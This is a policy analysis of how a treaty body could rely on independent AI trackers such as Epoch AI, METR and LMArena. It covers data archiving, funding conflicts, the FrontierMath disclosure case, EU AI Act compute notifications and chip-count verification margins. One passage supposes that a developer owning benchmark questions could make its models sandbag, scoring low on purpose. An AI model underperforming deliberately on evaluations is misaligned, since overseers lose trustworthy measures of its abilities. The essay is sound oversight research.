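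An agreement could avoid most of the drift by freezing one edition's estimates of benchmark difficulty and slope and scoring later models against them, so that old scores never change. The frozen scale would stop working once new models got nearly everything right, so the parties would have to agree every year or two on a replacement and on how to convert old triggers to it.

### Archives and their cost

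A standard way to preserve a dataset is to upload it to an archive such as Zenodo, which the physics laboratory CERN runs and which is free for ordinary use. Zenodo gives each version a digital object identifier (DOI), a permanent code that still leads to that version after researchers upload a newer one. Preprint servers similarly keep each numbered version of a paper. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gives a time horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and readers can still find that figure in the same version of the paper after METR changes its website. But a fixed paper doesn't preserve data kept elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues, for example, published a fixed paper about computing clusters but promised regular updates to the dataset behind it.

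Governments revise figures for growth and employment for years after first publishing them. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis therefore runs ALFRED, a database that stores successive versions, or "vintages", of economic statistics. Each figure has two dates, one for the period it describes and one for when it was published. A user can look up the growth rate for a particular quarter as it stood on a particular day. The same design would let a treaty body look up Epoch AI's estimate for the chips in Wuhu as it stood on 3 November 2026, separately from the current estimate.

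Storage would cost almost nothing. The four files in DataHub's copy of the model database total 8.8 megabytes, so a year of daily snapshots would take about 3 gigabytes. Explaining changes would take more work. At ten minutes per entry, an analyst would need about 67 hours to write a reason for each of the 404 entries in the data center log. Satellite images would be the main expense. One sharp image a year of each of the 99 listed sites would cost about $300,000 at $3,000 per image, though a treaty body could save money by keeping images only of the sites it asked about.

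Other organisations already hold copies that might help in a dispute. DataHub's is dated 19 March 2026. DataHub calls its links permanent but doesn't promise that the files behind them will never change, so they can't be relied on as an archive. It also says the full list of models has about 21,600 entries, while Epoch AI counts a few thousand. DataHub probably counted lines of text instead of models, because 21,600 entries in a 5.72-megabyte file would average only about 265 characters each, too few for records that often include a paper's abstract. The file may still be an accurate copy, but a party could use the discrepancy to cast doubt on it.

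GDELT Cloud's *AI Compute (Epoch AI)* describes another copy of Epoch AI's data, inside a commercial data service. GDELT Cloud matches each company in the data to its own list of organisations, which helps link chips to news events. But a mistaken match could assign a data center to the wrong owner, so this copy is weaker evidence of what Epoch AI originally published.

These copies are a useful backup if a treaty body forgot to make its own, but they shouldn't be the main record, since neither company has any duty to a treaty body or to the parties. Epoch AI's licence allows anyone to copy and republish its data with credit, so a treaty body could save the relevant files on the day it cited them, send a copy to the party concerned, and publish a hash of each file. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it would no longer match if anyone altered the file.

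## Who pays for the trackers

A saved copy with a matching hash can prove what a tracker published, but not whether a funder or client influenced the figure. To apply the test on interests, a treaty body would have to start with what the trackers disclose about their sources of income.

### Epoch AI's donors, clients and shares

Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more. The donations with stated amounts total $50.1 million since June 2022. Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave $47.8 million of that, or 96%. Five individuals gave a combined $1.4 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $646,000, and Sentinel Bio gave $165,000. Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot project, but the amount is not listed.

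A single $22.7 million general grant in October 2026 makes up nearly half of Coefficient's total funding for Epoch AI. In March 2026 Coefficient also gave $2.74 million for the data center tracker. Since all the free, downloadable data on chips and sites come from Epoch AI, a treaty body that used them would depend on one donor continuing to renew its grants. Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* defines a conflict of interest as a conflict between an individual's private interests and official duties. That covers a grant officer with a relative at Epoch AI, but not Epoch AI's dependence on the grants.

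The Chinese government could object that the list contains no Chinese donor or client. Opponents of limits in Washington could call the data partisan, because Coefficient also funds a lot of work on catastrophic risks from AI. Epoch AI says that it is neutral on whether AI progress is good and that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations. Its staff disagree among themselves. According to Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), one co-founder left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety, and another, Tamay Besiroglu, left with three colleagues to start Mechanize, which creates data for automating work.

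Epoch AI also sells research and advice. It developed a benchmark for OpenAI and evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI. The EU AI Office and the hedge fund Bridgewater consulted it, and Sequoia Capital Global Equities commissioned research on trends in reinforcement learning. The list of these engagements gives no amounts and may omit those under $30,000, so outsiders can't calculate what share of Epoch AI's income comes from AI developers. Epoch AI says it charges at least as much as industry consultants. It also says it prefers partners who make important decisions about AI, and those partners are likely to have the most at stake in an agreement.

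Epoch AI invests some of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money in the scenarios where its work matters most. This is a sensible hedge for a research institute, but it creates a possible conflict of interest, because Epoch estimates Nvidia's and AMD's sales and may own shares in both. Its funding page does not name the holdings or give their value, and it mentions no rule against trading shortly before a dataset comes out.

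### The FrontierMath case

In November 2024, Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems written by over 60 mathematicians. The investor Nat Friedman had paid for a pilot, and Epoch AI then approached several potential funders before reaching a deal with OpenAI.

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the problems and their solutions, but would not see the solutions to a holdout set of 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly.

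Epoch AI asked for permission to disclose before the November launch and got it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3. OpenAI said o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2%. That day Epoch AI added a footnote to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. The footnote did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the solutions.

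A post on the forum LessWrong made the arrangement widely known in January 2025. According to the post, the mathematicians had not known of OpenAI's role, and most had expected only Epoch AI to use their work. Besiroglu replied that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train models on the problems. One contributor asked how anyone could check such a promise. Besiroglu also pointed to the holdout set as a safeguard, but Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, then said the set was still in development. Glazer said Epoch AI could not vouch for OpenAI's score until the set was ready, though he believed the score was accurate.

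Epoch AI says its contract allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, as long as it didn't name the company. Epoch AI told only those who explicitly asked, and later called this a mistake.

In June 2025 Epoch AI promised to keep ownership of its future benchmarks, to give AI companies equal access to them, and to name the funders to every contributor and to the public before release. Its funding page now lists editorial independence among the things it considers before accepting a partner, which the June 2025 version of the list did not. The page still names OpenAI as a partner on FrontierMath in 2026, for work that includes an audit of the data. Epoch AI corrected errors in many of the problems that year.

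### Whether OpenAI's money changed the scores

The case shows a failure of disclosure, but no evidence has emerged that anyone altered a result, and some evidence suggests that nobody did. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that the released version of o3 solved only about 10% of the problems when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had probably used a version with more computing power, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The gap was similar for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32%, achieved with access to a programming tool, with Epoch AI's 11%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used better software or more computing power, but said it lacked "full insight into their methods".

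Epoch AI published both results even though they were unwelcome to a client, which is good evidence that it did not bias its own tests in OpenAI's favor. But if seeing the problems had helped OpenAI improve its models, the models would have done better in Epoch AI's tests too. An OpenAI employee denied that this had happened, though outsiders have only the company's word for it. According to a timeline by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, the employee said that OpenAI had downloaded the problems long after it finalized the training data, and had looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version.

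The holdout set can test the claim only roughly. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has, and the other 50 are equally hard. By chance alone, the two scores would differ by up to about 11 percentage points in nine cases out of ten. The holdout set would probably reveal if the model could solve only 10% of unseen problems, but not if its developer's knowledge of the solutions had raised its score from 20% to 25%.

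Epoch AI acknowledges that OpenAI's exclusive access to benchmark questions has reduced confidence in its models' scores. If a treaty treated high scores as suspicious, owning the questions would also make it easier for OpenAI to sandbag, or have its models score low on purpose.

### Laboratories as donors, hosts and customers

METR is stricter about its funding. It says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, and according to its *Why donate?*, it cannot take donations from frontier developers' employees or at their direction. It used to be more lenient. In *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, METR's founder, Barnes, said it was open to donations from such employees if they were not senior decision-makers and the donations made up less than half of its funding.

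METR accepts a significant amount of free model use from AI companies, for general research as well as for evaluations. Barnes wrote that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and gave this free use as an example. METR's website lists many of its donors but not the amounts they gave. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that it sorts information, including about its funding and its relationships with laboratories, into six levels of confidentiality. Some of what a treaty body would want to know could therefore be secret.

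Apollo Research, by contrast, argues in *Our norms* that evaluators deserve fair pay and says it generally charges market rates to the organisations it works for. It refuses payment that depends on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff with a financial interest in a company off that company's evaluation. These rules are sensible, but an evaluator that follows them can still lose a client by publishing unfavourable findings. METR charges no fees, but a developer could still stop giving it access to models.

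ARC Prize's founders, François Chollet and Mike Knoop, also started an AI laboratory, Ndea, in 2025, so they may benefit if ARC Prize's benchmarks make rival methods look weak.

LMArena depends much more directly on the companies it ranks. Its customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, Roof and Drew report in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. It also raised $150 million in January 2026 from investors including Felicis, the University of California and Andreessen Horowitz, according to LMArena (2026). The research firm Sacra estimates that LMArena, now called Arena, reached $100 million in annualized revenue in June 2026, and infers from the rapid growth that a few large customers provided much of the early revenue. If ten customers provided all of the $100 million in equal shares, for example, losing one would cost Arena $10 million a year.

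Artificial Analysis calls itself independent and offers custom benchmarking and advisory services. It displays the names of organisations that cite its work, including OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta. That list doesn't show which organisations pay it, so a treaty body would have to ask for the client list.

Investors buy SemiAnalysis's data to trade on it. A surprising estimate of chip shipments is worth most to them before anyone else knows it, which gives the firm a reason to delay or withhold public release. These investors have no common interest in a high or low figure, since some will bet that a chip company's shares will rise and others that they will fall.

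### How money could bend a figure

| Route | Possible harm under a treaty | What is on record |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of what to count | A donor pays for a map of one party's sites but not the other's | Donors earmark grants for particular datasets; no known case of earmarking to favour a party |
| Timing | A tracker holds back a revision until after a compliance meeting | OpenAI controlled when Epoch AI could name it as sponsor; no known case of a delayed figure |
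| Loss of access | An evaluator softens a report so that it can keep testing new models | OpenAI had the legal power to block some of METR's conclusions; METR says it changed none |
| Loss of a client | A company ranks its best customers too highly | LMArena let a few large developers test many versions privately; no proven link to payment |
| Ownership of shares | A tracker publishes a figure that raises the value of its own portfolio | Epoch AI holds AI stocks; no known case of a changed figure or a well-timed trade |

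The LMArena case is the closest to a documented bias in results, but payment for evaluations can't easily explain it, because researchers described the private testing in April 2025 and LMArena didn't launch its first paid product until that September. LMArena may have wanted early access to the developers' models, or future customers. *LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* says that LMArena vehemently denies helping anyone to game its rankings. It also describes the researchers as competitors, so they had an interest in the outcome too.

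The lack of known cases is more reassuring for some routes than for others. If an evaluator softened a sentence to keep its access, both the evaluator and the developer would have good reason not to mention it. Outsiders can see the assumptions in a published calculation, but an analyst could still choose ones that favor a particular result. For example, an analyst who wanted a high count of Nvidia's Hopper chips for fiscal year 2025 could add about 300,000 chips by using the lowest price in Epoch AI's range, and every step would look defensible.

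### Testing the remedies

More donors would make Epoch AI less dependent on Coefficient, but other donors would have to give another $45.6 million, about 20 times what they have given so far, to bring Coefficient's share of the listed donations down to half. The new donors would also need different interests. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences support both Epoch AI and METR, so citing both trackers does not fully protect a treaty body from one donor's influence. LMArena has many customers, but the AI developers among them all want to rank highly.

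Disclosure takes little effort and helps people who reuse the data. Our World in Data, which republishes FrontierMath scores, now tells readers about OpenAI's exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Trackers need to disclose more than their funders' names. In a December 2024 footnote, Epoch AI named OpenAI but left out the most important facts. A treaty body should ask each tracker for the amounts paid, and for any contract term that gives a payer ownership, early access or influence over publication.

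A ban on trading would be easy for Epoch AI to adopt. It could replace its AI and chip stocks with a broad index fund, which would still hold some of them but would be a weaker hedge. If it kept the stocks, it could publish its holdings and stop trading for a few weeks before each release. A similar ban could cover the staff of SemiAnalysis but not its clients, because many of them subscribe in order to trade. A treaty body that bought the firm's data could instead require a record of when each client received a figure.

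Outside audits work best when the auditor can see everything. LMArena has published its ranking code and a fraction of its data, and says this lets anyone audit the leaderboard. Outsiders can check the calculation, but not whether the unpublished votes would give the same ranking. LMArena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* requires developers to confirm in writing that a model tested before release is the one they will release, and LMArena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. An auditor with access to both versions could check whether they match. An audit of published figures would not reveal that a dataset was never created because nobody paid for it.

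The parties to an agreement could also fund the trackers, as governments do for Landmine Monitor. Epoch AI's largest grant would buy only about 730 H100s at 2025 prices, so the cost would be trivial for either the United States or China. But a government could stop paying after being asked an awkward question, or pay only for research on the other side. Both would be harder if the parties paid several years in advance into a common fund with no earmarks.

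A common fund would still leave the trackers dependent on the governments they help to judge, and both governments might prefer estimates low enough to avoid trouble. Foundations should therefore keep paying part of the cost, so that the governments couldn't shut down an inconvenient dataset by agreeing to stop funding it.

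## How official bodies use these trackers, and what changes when figures have consequences

Governments already use the trackers, mainly to describe trends and to plan. No regulator appears to have fined or accused anyone based on a tracker's figure yet, so evidence about how reliable the figures would be if they had such consequences has to come from similar cases. Some of what follows is inference.

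### What officials have cited

The International AI Safety Report 2026 is probably the closest thing to a common official account of AI. More than 100 independent experts worked on it, including an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. Its chart of training compute comes from Epoch AI, and it gives the same growth rate, about fivefold a year. The report calculates that if this growth continues until 2030, the largest models will take about 3,000 times as much compute as today's. The text leaves out Epoch's 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year, which over five years would give a range of about 1,000 to 7,800 times.

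The experts kept some other uncertainty, giving a range of twofold to sixfold for the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency. They also use METR's time horizons to suggest that AI could complete days-long software projects by 2030, but warn that METR's tasks lack the messiness of real work. None of these figures is binding. Epoch AI's data support one of four scenarios for 2030, in which rapid progress continues. A government planning for that scenario would probably make much the same plans whether compute grew 1,000-fold or 3,000-fold.

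More depended on tracker data in the EU. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) used Epoch AI's data to forecast how many models would exceed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by August 2025, January 2026 and August 2026. Their study, *Training Compute Thresholds*, was written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. They reported the wide uncertainty in their forecasts, which range from 25 to 2,007 models across the three dates. Epoch AI's list in mid-2025 had 33 such models, near the bottom of that range.

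Erben and colleagues recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP so that officials could focus on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. One of the four authors, Jaime Sevilla, co-founded Epoch AI, which says it makes no policy recommendations. The study includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of its authors' employers or the Commission. Still, a treaty body receiving such advice would want to know that the adviser also helped produce the data.

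Some official use of these trackers isn't public. Epoch AI lists the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as a client for consultations in 2024/25, and says it can't always publish its work for governments on sensitive topics. Outsiders therefore can't tell which figures British officials relied on, or whether the officials saw the uncertainty intervals around them.

Federal Reserve staff noted the main weakness of Epoch AI's cluster data, calling the Chinese figures lower bounds. In the debate over export controls, the US Commerce Department's count of Huawei's 2025 chips was a quarter of Epoch AI's. Official and outside counts can also disagree when foreign secrecy is not a factor. For example, the state regulator and Cleanview gave different counts of the gas turbines at Colossus 2.

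### How developers notify the EU

The EU already requires declarations of the kind a treaty would need. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) came out two weeks before this duty took effect in August 2025.

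Under the guidelines, a developer estimates a model's total compute before the main pretraining run starts, since it has to allocate chips in advance anyway. If the estimate reaches the threshold, the developer notifies the Commission then. Otherwise it has to keep checking the total throughout the model's development and use. The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it, including any approximations.

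The European Commission treats later training by the same developer as part of the same model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 would therefore count as one model, with their training compute added together, whereas the MIRI draft sets a separate limit for R1's post-training. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it, but it has to supply the evidence.

For the first year, the Commission could receive notifications but could not punish a developer that failed to send one. Since 2 August 2026 it can demand information, test models, have them withdrawn from the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. Officials spent that first year in technical discussions with developers, and they still regard such discussions as their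 first resort.

The Commission's account of that year gives no number of notifications and names no models. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of notified figures with public estimates, and outsiders couldn't make one without the notifications. The Commission could, but it might not learn much. The guidelines use 2.3×10^25 FLOP as an example of a notified figure. Epoch AI's best label, Confident, allows for an error of a factor of 3, so its estimate for the same model would have to be above 6.9×10^25 FLOP before it clearly contradicted the developer's figure. The two figures could also differ because developers notify before training, while Epoch AI makes its estimates after release, and plans can change in between.

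Erben and colleagues propose a check that doesn't need a tracker. Each developer would report two estimates of compute, one based on its chips and the other on parameters and tokens. The two methods normally agree to within a factor of two, and a gap of more than tenfold would be evidence of a violation. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check wouldn't detect fraud, because the developer supplies the inputs to both calculations.

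A tracker's estimate could also lead to a formal decision through the Commission's scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* describes. The panel can alert the Commission to a model, and the Commission can then classify the model as posing systemic risk even if it is below the threshold. An outside estimate could therefore prompt a case without being the legal basis for the decision, though nothing in the guidelines suggests that this has happened.

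### An outside count beside an official one

Outsiders can check compliance with another duty under the same law, which requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. AIAL, a research group in Dublin that studies AI accountability, had found 39 summaries by 7 August 2026 and thought that 20 models lacked one (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026).

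Three weeks later the Commission sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries nor joined its informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission's count was higher than AIAL's, even though the Commission counted companies and AIAL counted models. AIAL may have missed smaller developers, or the Commission may have included companies whose summaries it considered not detailed enough.

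A model database could help with such a search. The Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose if it can produce language, or images or video from text, and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that were probably above that level. Many of them don't need a summary yet, since enforcement for older models starts in 2027, but a regulator could work through the list and ask about the rest.

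### What changes when a figure can cost something

If a treaty body could penalise a party partly because of a tracker's estimate, companies would probably publish less. The training-data summaries show how little a company can disclose even when the law requires disclosure. AIAL found that developers used phrases such as "may use", that Google had issued one document for a whole family of models, and that no developer listed the websites it had crawled, although the official template calls for them. AIAL could find a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax.

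Developers could benefit from withholding figures even under a rule meant to protect the innocent. If the treaty body acted only when the whole 90% interval was above 10^25 FLOP, a developer that published enough for a Confident label could face action at a central estimate of 3×10^25. A developer that published nothing would get a Speculative label and be safe up to a central estimate of 3.1×10^26. To remove this advantage, the treaty body would need the right to demand figures from any developer whose interval was too wide. The Commission's requests in August were similar, since they went to companies that had stayed silent.

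Owners could also build sites that are harder to measure. This is an inference, since owners have no treaty to evade today, but Amazon already has a standard building design with no obvious fans outside. A limit on each site would also encourage companies to split a campus into parts far enough apart to count as separate sites. Erben and colleagues expect the same problem with training compute, because any definition of it gives developers a reason to design methods that comply with the wording but defeat its purpose.

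They also warn that companies could time their disclosures to move a threshold. One option they consider would set the EU threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, which would be 5×10^25 FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If xAI had persuaded analysts that it had completed a run of 10^27 FLOP, a dubious claim, the threshold would have been 10^26 FLOP, and every model trained with an amount of compute between those two thresholds would have escaped the extra obligations.

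Trackers could face lawsuits or threats of lawsuits. An EU fine for a company with a turnover of $100 billion could reach $3 billion, about 60 times the total donations Epoch AI has received since 2022, counting only those with stated amounts. A company with that much at stake could easily afford to sue a small nonprofit. The risk of lawsuits is an inference, but OpenAI's legal power to block some of METR's conclusions is a precedent for pressure through contracts. An agreement could make the treaty body legally responsible for any figure it used in a case, which would give companies less reason to sue the tracker.

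A party could fit its declaration to the public estimate, which would be the hardest effect to detect. For example, a party that held 120,000 H100e and saw a published interval of 80,000 to 180,000 could declare 85,000 without contradicting it. No case of this is on record, but Epoch AI has honestly made the opposite adjustment, replacing its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips with Amazon's own figure. Once either side has adjusted its figure to match the other's, their agreement is no longer evidence that the number is right. To guard against this, the tracker could send the treaty body a hash of its new estimate before the deadline for declarations and publish the estimate only afterwards.

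### Three ways to use the data

The treaty body could cite a tracker's figures as published, as the International AI Safety Report does. This costs nothing and keeps the tracker independent. But the treaty body would have to accept the tracker's units, gaps and timetable. Epoch AI's sales data, for example, don't show which country the chips are in.

The treaty body could instead pay for a dataset built to an agreed specification. The contract could require a count by country, in the treaty's own unit, with fixed snapshots and a reason for every revision. The Joint Research Centre did something similar when it ran a pool of 15 outside experts, who produced six studies on the AI Act. However, an accused party could object that the body judging it had also paid for the evidence. To weaken that objection, the parties would have to agree on the specification before anyone knew the results, and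 the contract would have to let the accused party see the work.

The treaty body could also take a tracker's open model, such as Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's chip sales, and run it with declared inputs in place of the analysts' guesses. For example, Nvidia's Hopper revenue of $75.3 billion in fiscal year 2025, at Epoch AI's middle price of $28,500 per chip, gives 2.64 million chips. If all the buyers were in member countries, and those countries declared a total of 2.3 million chips, about 340,000 would seem to be missing.

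An estimate from public inputs has the usual margin of error of a factor of 1.5, so Nvidia might have sold as few as 1.76 million chips. A gap of up to about 880,000 chips could therefore come from error in the estimate, and a gap of 340,000 would be no reason to suspect anyone.

Now suppose that Nvidia had to declare its Hopper revenue and average price, and that auditors confirmed each to within 3%. Allow another 4% of sales for chips still in transit, and 2% of the declared total for mistakes in the owners' counts. These margins are invented, and each represents a 90% interval. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

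margin² = (3% of sales)² + (3% of sales)² + (4% of sales)² + (2% of declared total)²

The margin is about 160,000 chips. A gap of 340,000 is more than twice that, so the treaty body would have good reason to ask where the chips went. The owners might have scrapped some or resold them outside the agreement, in which case they could show the paperwork.

The result still depends heavily on the declared price:

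| Inputs | Hoppers sold | Gap from the declared 2.3 million | Gap needed before it means anything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public estimates, middle price of $28,500 | 2.64 million | 340,000 | 880,000 |
| Declared revenue, declared price of $28,500 | 2.64 million | 340,000 | 160,000 |
| Declared revenue, declared price of $25,000 | 3.01 million | 710,000 | 180,000 |
| Declared revenue, declared price of $32,000 | 2.35 million | 50,000 | 140,000 |

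Both extreme prices are within Epoch AI's public range, and the lower one matches the average implied by Jensen Huang's figures. If Nvidia wanted to help its customers hide chips, it could declare a price of $32,000, and the gap would become too small to be worth investigating. The treaty body should therefore check the price against buyers' invoices, preferably from several countries.

Even with the narrower margin, 160,000 chips could remain hidden. Using 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, they could reach MIRI's Strict Threshold in under five hours.
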